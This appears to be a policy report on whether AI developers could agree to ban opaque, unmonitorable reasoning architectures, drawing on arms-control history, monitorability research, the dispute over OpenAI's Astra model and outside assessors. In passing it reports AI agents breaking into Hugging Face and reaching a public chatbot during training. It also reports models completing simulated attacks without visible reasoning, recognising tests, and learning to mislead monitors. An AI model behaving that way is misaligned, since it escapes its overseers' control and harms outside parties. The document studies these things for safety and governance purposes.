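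During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but satellites had made a similar agreement possible by 1972. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for mobile missiles, until it realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides agreed in 1987, after American negotiators found a less intrusive method. A sensor at a missile plant would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

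The 1987 agreement is the most persuasive of these cases because the same two countries had earlier failed to agree on the same weapons. Much else changed in those years, though, including the Soviet leadership. The argument also risks being circular, since an observer who knows that talks failed may be readier to judge that inspection would have been dangerous. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by relying on what officials wrote at the time. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause them all.

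*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have used arms control agreements to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees negotiations between the superpowers partly as a way to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that a state seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost, so its ambition alone does not explain why it would refuse a deal.

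The test moratorium and the Biological Weapons Convention both fit the theory fairly well, though the article does not use either as evidence. The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors look for underground tests, reportedly because they might have exposed its exaggerations. Biological weapons research can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories, so rivals cannot easily detect it without help. Under the theory, a ban without inspectors should fail in such conditions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without providing for inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it.

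### From states and scientists to companies

Three cases are too few to show what makes restraint last, especially when they differ in so many ways. The pause that biologists kept was the shortest, involved the fewest rivals who could gain from secrecy, and covered experiments that put the experimenters themselves at risk. All three cases are also famous, whereas quiet restraint and bans that were never proposed leave fewer records. None of the cases involves a developer that doesn't yet know whether a method works at all.

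An AI company can profit from a secret more easily than an academic can. A biologist who never publishes a forbidden experiment gets no credit for it, but a company can sell a better model for years without revealing how it was built. AI companies also have no common funder like the NIH. Investors may reward a risky method, and a developer might announce its success to impress them, much as the Soviet Union wanted its weapons tests to be noticed.

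Companies differ from states in ways that could help restraint. Governments can question, search and fine companies, but no authority could do this to the two superpowers. Company staff can also resign and join a rival without fleeing the country. The Soviet programme kept its secret from 1975 to 1989 in a state that punished disclosure and controlled its borders. A company of similar size would find secrecy harder to maintain, although a small team working on one training method might keep it secret for long enough to gain an advantage.

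Companies also face a conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who examined a developer's training runs for a banned method would also see its data, software and plans, which rivals could copy if they learned of them. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the same difficulty as a central technical problem for future treaties between states. Developers would accept inspection more easily if it worked like the sensor at the missile plant and revealed only whether a model used the banned method.

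## Technical studies of whether a method pays and whether its use can be seen

Developers can agree on a rule against a method most easily while none of them knows whether it would gain from using it, and they can keep the rule more easily if rivals would notice a breach. Research on opaque reasoning suggests that until recently all developers were unsure whether they would gain from it, but that at least one probably now knows more than its rivals. It also suggests that a breach could go unnoticed for a long time unless developers disclosed much more about their models than they do now.

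### What a developer might gain

A model that reasons in text must compress its work at every step. It computes with thousands of numbers, picks one token (a word or part of a word), and starts the next step from the text so far. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while an internal state of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each holds about 131,000 bits. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which predates Astra, lists this loss among the reasons to expect developers to switch to opaque reasoning. It also gives the counterargument that the model may not need most of the information it discards, and that starting each step from a definite token may help its early layers to specialise.

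Opaque reasoning can slow training. An ordinary model learns from text that already exists, so the chips can work on every token of a passage at once. If the computation for each token needs the previous token's final internal state, the chips have to process the passage in order. Recurrent depth avoids this problem because it repeats layers within each token, but a model that runs all its layers four times needs roughly four times as long for each batch of training data. Training runs rarely last more than six months, so such a model would see fewer batches, and larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

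These drawbacks matter less in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, because the model already writes its answers one token at a time during that stage. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much computing power for initial training as for later stages, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied that the company had used about the same amount for each.

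The early experiments did not settle whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. In 2024 Hao and colleagues converted an ordinary model to opaque reasoning through further training. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues built a recurrent-depth model and kept its training manageable by using only the last few repetitions to adjust the model. According to *13 Arguments*, neither model's benchmark scores looked very good, and nobody had made opaque reasoning work at scale. A forecasting market cited in the essay put the chance that the first transformative AI systems would reason mainly in text at 47 percent, so forecasters were about as unsure as the developers in the running example.

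The evidence for a gain has since become stronger. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each token, and that this seems to make them more capable. That weakens the argument from past failures, but outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the architecture rather than from better data or more training.

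Recurrent depth may bring a commercial gain because, as Hashim explains, it can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Readable reasoning, by contrast, costs money to produce. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which adds up over millions of requests.

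Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Developers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, to detect misuse and to train later models. A commenter on *13 Arguments* adds that a model can review its written steps and learn from its mistakes, which may be harder with internal numbers. Customers get less of this value if they cannot see the full text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats keeping exact reasoning traces from outsiders, who can use them to copy a model's abilities, as a safety measure.

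A developer that has trained a large model with recurrent depth knows much more about these benefits and drawbacks than one that has only read about them. The industry may therefore be moving from a situation where no developer knows whether it would gain to one where some developers privately know. In the running example, a developer whose test succeeded stops supporting a ban unless it thinks the method probably works for its rival too.

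### Readability can decline without the method

A ban on opaque reasoning is meant to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can tell what a model is doing and whether it is about to cause harm. OpenAI's November 2026 study used two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. The other, controllability, is how well it can change its chain of thought when instructed to, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A high score on either suggests that the model is harder to monitor.

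The study examined four influences on these measures:

| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Better initial training | Improves reasoning without text |
| Some changes of architecture | Improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on data written by other models | Can increase controllability |

A ban on recurrent depth would affect only one of these four influences. Developers measure the quality of initial training by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning, ordinary progress in initial training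 makes models harder to monitor even when every developer obeys the ban.

Controllability has risen much faster. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* and Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, both reporting OpenAI's own tests.

| Model | Length of reasoning | Instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|---|
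| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two models had to control a longer text, which is harder, so their scores are not comparable with the others'. The rise from 1.7 to 60.9 percent is a like-for-like comparison.

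Researchers do not yet understand this trend well enough to predict it. A study of more than 13 models, published in March 2026 by OpenAI and several universities, found that one kind of reinforcement learning cut controllability to less than a tenth of its earlier level. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. Both findings may be right if the effect depends on the type of training or on the model.

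OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests, and the ability to change a chain of thought does not show an intention to deceive. But there is more direct evidence of a decline in a Financial Express report that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

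Even with full access to a model, it can be hard to say why monitoring has become less effective. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that architecture changes had not caused the decline in Astra's monitorability, whereas Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant cause. Rivals that had agreed to a ban would have had to decide whether to treat this decline as a breach. A model that is hard to monitor does not prove that its developer broke the ban, because a developer can comply and still build a model that nobody can monitor.

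### Counting opaque steps

To enforce a ban on opaque reasoning, developers would need to agree on how much reasoning a model may do between pieces of readable text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of computations in a model where each computation depends on the one before and the chain does not pass through something people can read.

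A toy model with three layers, each counted as one step, has an opaque depth of 3 if it writes four words of reasoning, because the chain passes through readable text after every third step. The model can also look back at numbers it computed for earlier words, but it uses them only in later layers, so this does not lengthen the chain. If the model runs its layers twice before each word, the depth is 6. If it writes nothing and passes its final internal state straight into the next round, four rounds give a depth of 12.

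Layers differ between designs, so the real measure counts simpler operations that each combine two numbers into one. Adding up 8,192 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 13 rounds. For a standard model, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth = layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *n* + 17),

where *w* is the number of values in the internal state, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. An invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160.

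| Variant of the invented model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Reasons in text, however long | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers twice per token | 10,320 |
| Runs all its layers ten times per token | 51,600 |
| Passes on its internal state for 1,000 rounds without text | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth. Redwood Research says that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that it would be surprised if any secret model of that kind had more than twice that depth. The measure therefore separates fully opaque reasoning from current practice very clearly, but it is less useful for detecting recurrent depth, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers.

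The result also depends on what counts as readable. In Redwood Research's version, a model's written steps count only if it first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, such as prose, code or images. The model may not add new symbols whose meaning it learns for itself, and its developer may not turn ordinary words into a code for its internal state. But the developer may use any amount of normal reinforcement learning, even if this makes the text illegible, so a model can have a low opaque depth when nobody can follow its reasoning. Redwood Research chose this permissive definition so that developers could calculate depth from a design before training begins.

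The measure also has known faults. Redwood Research attributes the high depth of one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to long chains of very small calculations that are not a real concern. The measure can also fail to detect when models that already reason opaquely start sharing their internal states with each other instead of communicating in text.

Arav Dhoot examined how much current models depend on text by replicating an earlier experiment, giving eleven models hints to the answers to test questions. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when a hint required nontrivial computation, they had to write that computation out. A deeper model could do more of the computation without writing it out.

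### What rivals could see for themselves

Rivals can test a developer's released models and measure how fast they generate text, but neither directly reveals the architecture. A model may be slow because it is large, and one that solves hard problems without written reasoning may have had better initial training.

Suppose a sudden improvement in unwritten reasoning appears in 80 percent of quarters in which a rival uses the banned method and in 40 percent of quarters in which it does not. After seeing one, a developer that had put the chance of a breach at one in five would raise it to one in three. With the payoffs and discount factor used earlier for imperfect alarms, a signal with that many false alarms would deter a breach only if it detected breaches at least 91 percent of the time.

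Astra shows how little outsiders may learn about a model's design. An anonymous source reported that it uses recurrent depth, and OpenAI's chief scientist replied only that its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That leaves open whether the model uses recurrence and whether the change is significant, since Redwood Research estimates that doubling depth is equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

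A breach inside a company may also be undetectable from its released models, because the company could build an opaque model for its own use and train a readable product on that model's output. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies say whether they train models on the output of much deeper ones.

### What a developer would disclose

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to report the range of opaque serial depths across all their general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would also publish their policy on risky architectures and roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to such architectures.

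An outside evaluator would confirm the reports without needing to see the designs. It could interview employees, who could also contact it if a report was false. The company could state each depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. Much like the sensor at the missile plant, this would let rivals learn that a model was, say, three times as deep as a known one but not how it worked.

The scheme depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Understanding AI reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although doing so was his job. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

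Without this external monitoring, developers could still publish their own depth figures. But a developer that had broken the ban could publish a false figure, so these figures would provide little evidence of compliance unless staff were likely to expose false ones.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for ICML 2026, proposes that companies publish four indicators of how natural and faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently publishes all four.

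Outside review has worked at least once. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded some models for what they wrote in their reasoning, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and judged that it removed 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. OpenAI reported the error itself, so the case does not show that reviewers could find a breach a company wanted to hide.

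### Banning an architecture or requiring an outcome

In August 2026 AI safety researchers debated online whether developers should ban opaque architectures or agree that their models must stay monitorable, however they built them. The two rules give different answers when architecture and readability do not go together:

| | Model stays monitorable | Model becomes hard to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer avoids the architecture** | Keeps both rules | Breaks only the outcome rule |
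| **Developer uses the architecture** | Breaks only the architecture rule | Breaks both rules |

The opening post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, favoured a rule based on outcomes. Companies would use a model internally only if, in tests, it failed to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to draw out that ability. The monitor could use any technique the company used in practice, including tools that interpret the model's internal numbers. The post argued that both supporters and critics of opaque reasoning could accept this rule, since those who think such reasoning can be monitored could prove it by passing the test. A company that failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the failure. The post suggested starting with a joint statement instead of a full ban.

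One reply objected that the test comes too late. By the time a company can run it, staff have spent months building a model they badly want to release, and redoing the training run would be extremely expensive. The reply predicted arguments over how hard the testers should have tried, after which the company would partly fix the problem and release the model.

This cost makes an outcome rule harder to keep. In the running example, a developer whose test has succeeded gains 7 by breaking a ban. If it has also finished its main training run, and replacing the model would cost another 5, it gains 12 by breaking the rule. The threat of losing rivals' cooperation would then have to be much stronger to deter it.

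The effort needed to reverse a loss of monitorability depends on what caused it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that an extra stage of training improved monitoring in three test models. Earlier training had shortened the reasoning of one model, taught another to mislead a monitor, and changed a third through artificial documents. Because architecture had not caused the problem in any of these models, the result does not show that further training could restore monitoring in a model whose architecture no longer requires it to write down its reasoning.

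The original poster replied that a company is easier to persuade to give up a method once there is clear evidence of harm. But that evidence may arrive slowly. Suppose ordinary models gain 10 points in unwritten reasoning with each generation, models with the new architecture gain 15, and tests can reliably detect only a gap of at least 12 points. The gap would be 5 points after one generation and 10 after two, so tests would not reliably detect it until the third, when the company's software and staff might already depend on the architecture.

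Participants also disagreed about which rule would be clearer. One thought opaque reasoning was too vague a category for a binding ban and preferred one test covering every cause of declining readability. Another pointed out that models whose opaque depth can grow without limit fit a precise mathematical definition. Both have a point, because the definition is clear in extreme cases but any limit near current practice would be arbitrary. If developers capped opaque depth at 17,000, the invented 60-layer model could still run its layers three times per token, for a depth of 15,480. If they banned repeated layers altogether, they would rule out some models no deeper than those they allowed.

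Outcome tests leave more room for dispute because the result depends heavily on how testers set them up. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. The checker missed 19 percent of the violations when given only the actions, but 51 percent when also given the full written reasoning. The cause is unknown. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluation less effective.

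Other choices can raise the score. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring improves if the monitor can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its answers. A developer near the limit could therefore pass by choosing a favourable procedure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and code, which would help developers agree on a common procedure. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models are getting better at recognising artificial tests and may behave differently in them. A participant in the August debate also noted that tests cover only known kinds of misbehaviour. People who read a chain of thought sometimes notice a problem they were not looking for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers still don't understand the limits of many monitoring techniques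 well.

OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed perplexity as a possible basis for common limits. A limit on perplexity would slow one cause of declining readability that an architecture ban does not address, but scores would be hard to compare across companies. The commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on how a company splits text into tokens and on its training data, and that they do not reflect anything a model learns in later training.

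When developers have nobody to settle their disputes, a limit on opaque depth is easier to follow than an outcome rule, because developers can calculate whether a design complies before spending money on it and honest ones are less likely to break the rule by accident. Rivals would still struggle to see a breach, and models could still become harder to monitor for other reasons. One participant in the August debate proposed combining an architecture rule with regular publication of monitoring results, without a pass mark. A developer would then have less to gain from choosing a favourable test, and its rivals could watch for a decline without treating each bad result as a breach.

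## What AI developers have pledged and done

Researchers at rival AI companies publicly endorsed keeping models' reasoning readable more than a year before the first report that one of those companies had made it harder to read. Their advice left each company free to decide, so OpenAI could have adopted recurrent depth without breaking any known promise. Companies have restrained the general pace of development more, but mostly after accidents or under public pressure.

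### Advice on readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that choices companies make for other purposes, such as adopting an architecture that lets a model reason internally, could end people's ability to read how AI models reason. The 41 authors included eleven people at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, who gave their own views and not necessarily their employers'. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was an author, as was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later criticised OpenAI over its Astra model.

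The paper recommended that companies develop tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. It did not recommend that anyone forgo an architecture. A developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with one that made reasoning unreadable, and would record its decision in the system card if it released the model.

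Korbak and colleagues left companies this freedom because a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might rule out some methods of making models safer. Some researchers hope to do so by rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers, even though this can make the written reasoning a less faithful record. Korbak and colleagues thought a company might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour.

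Rivals would find it hard to hold a company to advice if the company decides when the exceptions apply. The request to publish would help them more, because a company that followed it would reveal a change of architecture when it released the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A regulator could therefore learn of a change even if rivals did not.

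The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, came closer to a rule about the method itself. Its January *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until researchers could learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its written reasoning. For example, the Forum suggested, a company might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

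However, the recommendation applied only "all else equal", and the Forum added that other considerations might override it. In the running example, all else is equal only for a developer that expects to gain nothing from the method. A developer whose test has succeeded would gain 7 by using the method alone, and it could do so and still follow the Forum's advice if it weighed the loss of readability and decided that the gain mattered more.

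### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. According to Hashim, the report's source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the single worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

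The figure comes from OpenAI, but the claim about recurrent depth comes from the anonymous source. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred a request for details back to his post. OpenAI's November study does not establish which architectural changes Astra contains. Outsiders cannot convert Pachocki's figure into a number of layers because OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 had.

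Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* sets out the argument behind the reply. Developers have added layers to their models for years without alarming anyone, and running the same layers twice should affect monitoring no more than building a model with twice as many. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 120 layers, the essay's guess for GPT-4, needs nine passes and must write something down at least eight times. One twice as deep needs five passes and must write at least four times. In this simplified picture, a monitor still has several chances to notice the plan, but half as many as before.

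The reply is less reassuring about later models, because Pachocki did not promise to keep them within the same range. Depth would rise 32-fold if each of the next five generations doubled it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could increase the repetition until nobody could monitor the chain of thought, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

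OpenAI has some practical reasons of its own to stop at a few repetitions. Each one uses computing power that the model could use to write more text, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and a model that learned to reason from human writing cannot yet learn to keep looping until it solves a problem. These limits would restrain OpenAI only until someone found a technique that worked better or used less computing power.

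Some critics object to even small steps in this direction. Hashim says they want a norm that no company should ever give up monitorability for performance. Developers would agree on such a norm more easily than on how much extra depth is too much, but few rivals could detect a breach themselves. The public learned of the alleged change in Astra through a leak, after OpenAI had built the model.

The report may also have made OpenAI's rivals more hopeful about the method. Mynet says that, according to The Information, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique too. That doesn't show either company uses it, and they may have discussed whether to avoid it. Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability, which suggests he sees an industry-wide problem. If so, OpenAI might welcome a common rule even though it may have been the first to use the method.

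### Promises about the pace of development

Company leaders have made broader promises about the pace of AI development, most of which depend on what rivals do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei supported a pause only if others joined. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause that had not depended on what rivals did, and in June it called for a joint pause that the parties could verify. Anthropic's change of position is consistent with a fear of falling behind while others carried on.

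Hassabis proposed an outside body instead of a bargain between companies. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) describes the plan, which he published on 14 July. The United States would create a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and the federal government would supervise it. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary.

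On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) lists the essay's three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, firms in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, and governments would cooperate internationally. Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

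Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised that day to give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right and suggested that companies review one another's models, but he did not commit xAI to Amodei's plan for evaluators. With peer review, developers could police a rule without an outside body, but they would have to show competitors their unreleased work. States have refused inspection because of this kind of exposure.

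Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's essay correct but did not offer to let evaluators into Google DeepMind. None of the four leaders promised to give up a particular method. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and wanted evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

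On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says the accord relies mainly on industry self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. A company that broke it would therefore mainly risk its reputation, and only if others learned of the breach.

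### Why companies held back

Companies also slowed some of their work in 2026, and the causes they gave say something about whether their restraint depended on one another.

| Step | Condition on rivals | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the release of its Mythos model | None known | Its assessment of the model's cybersecurity risks |
| OpenAI slows development of Astra | None known | The model's hacking abilities |
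| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | None known | Its own safety incidents |
| Anthropic delays training of new models by six weeks | None known | Unclear |
| OpenAI promises to admit outside evaluators | It followed Anthropic's promise | Anthropic's example, after OpenAI's own incidents |

OpenAI's own accidents explain much of its restraint. In the summer, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, the company paused work on its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch links the pause to a series of safety incidents. In one of them, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

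Further accidents would have hurt OpenAI whether or not its rivals also paused. California has since sued the company, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that expects to bear that much harm itself holds back without a rule, but it resumes once it thinks it has fixed the problem, even if the danger to everyone else remains.

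OpenAI has said that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it acted without knowing whether they applied comparable standards. If it did lose ground, a common rule would have reduced the loss. Outsiders cannot check how large the loss was, and a company that wants shared limits has a reason to emphasize the disadvantages of acting alone.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain. InfoCom reports that the company said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. It may have been acting on Amodei's proposal, or it may have decided a delay would hurt it less once its closest rival had slowed down. Only the second explanation would make the delay an example of restraint that depends on a rival's conduct, and the public record doesn't show which is correct.

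Amodei's main reasons for his September appeal were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He was also under pressure from within the industry. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A company can lose skilled staff and public trust through a resignation, so employees may be able to restrain a developer when rivals can't.

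Critics have suggested less admirable motives. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that the appeal may have been an attempt to head off government regulation as opposition grew in Congress and around planned data centres. The Business Times notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. The planned sales gave them a reason to reassure investors about accidents, but also a reason to keep growing.

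One initiative, talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body, clearly predates the September alarm. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's July essay had prompted the talks. The talks suggest some lasting interest in common rules, although a body that tests models before release would not necessarily limit how companies train them.

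### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would send assessors to work inside the company. The table draws on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff assessors may speak to |
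| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal numbers during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, because employees do not normally need approval to talk to colleagues. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to interview staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

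OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors may ask to speak to employees whom the company has not approved in advance. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners, but criticises OpenAI for not mentioning Altman's stronger promise when it announced them.

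The limits on interviews matter most for a rule against a hidden method. Redwood Research's proposal for tracking opaque reasoning relies on employees to tell an outside evaluator if their company files a false report. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Such an employee therefore could not discuss a breach with the assessors without OpenAI learning of the contact.

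Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections would make it awkward for OpenAI to suppress a bad result that assessors had already found, but would do less to help assessors find one.

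Two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, Korbak and Balesni, had led the writing of the 2025 position paper. Balesni later described seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly committed the company to much more. All three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from that commitment. They have inside knowledge of the company but are also in dispute with it. Mother Jones also has a disclosed conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

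More time on site would not solve every problem. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and spent six days there in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt, who took part, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

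None of the four assessments is meant to establish whether OpenAI uses recurrent depth, and Zvi points out that none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo's comes closest because it will test, among other claims, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at sabotage. Rivals would learn from a good result that OpenAI's models remained monitorable, whatever their architecture, but not whether OpenAI had kept a ban on the method.

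OpenAI's motives for admitting assessors may also affect how long the arrangement lasts. Zvi says nobody forced the company, while ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements came two months after Anthropic's promise and in the same week as coverage of California's lawsuit, so competition for public trust and fear of legal trouble may both have influenced the decision. If either pressure faded, OpenAI could let short agreements expire without breaking them.

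### Proposals for common limits

A limited search found no pledge by any developer to forgo recurrent depth or opaque reasoning, before or after the Astra dispute. OpenAI has instead proposed limits on capability. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now read the chain of thought.

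Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea by proposing that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This resembles the outcome rule researchers had debated in August, so it would not in itself forbid recurrent depth. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

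Pachocki's essay also gave rivals some information about what OpenAI would give up under a limit. OpenAI's recent model had a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and the company expected further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.72 would therefore require OpenAI to stop before reaching a gain it expects. Less advanced developers could keep improving until they reached the same limit, so the leader would lose some of its lead.

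For now, however, OpenAI gives up little by supporting unspecified limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. Pachocki accepted that publishing them would show competitors where his company stood, but said the urgency of common standards outweighed this. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such openness can lead closely matched rivals to take more risks.

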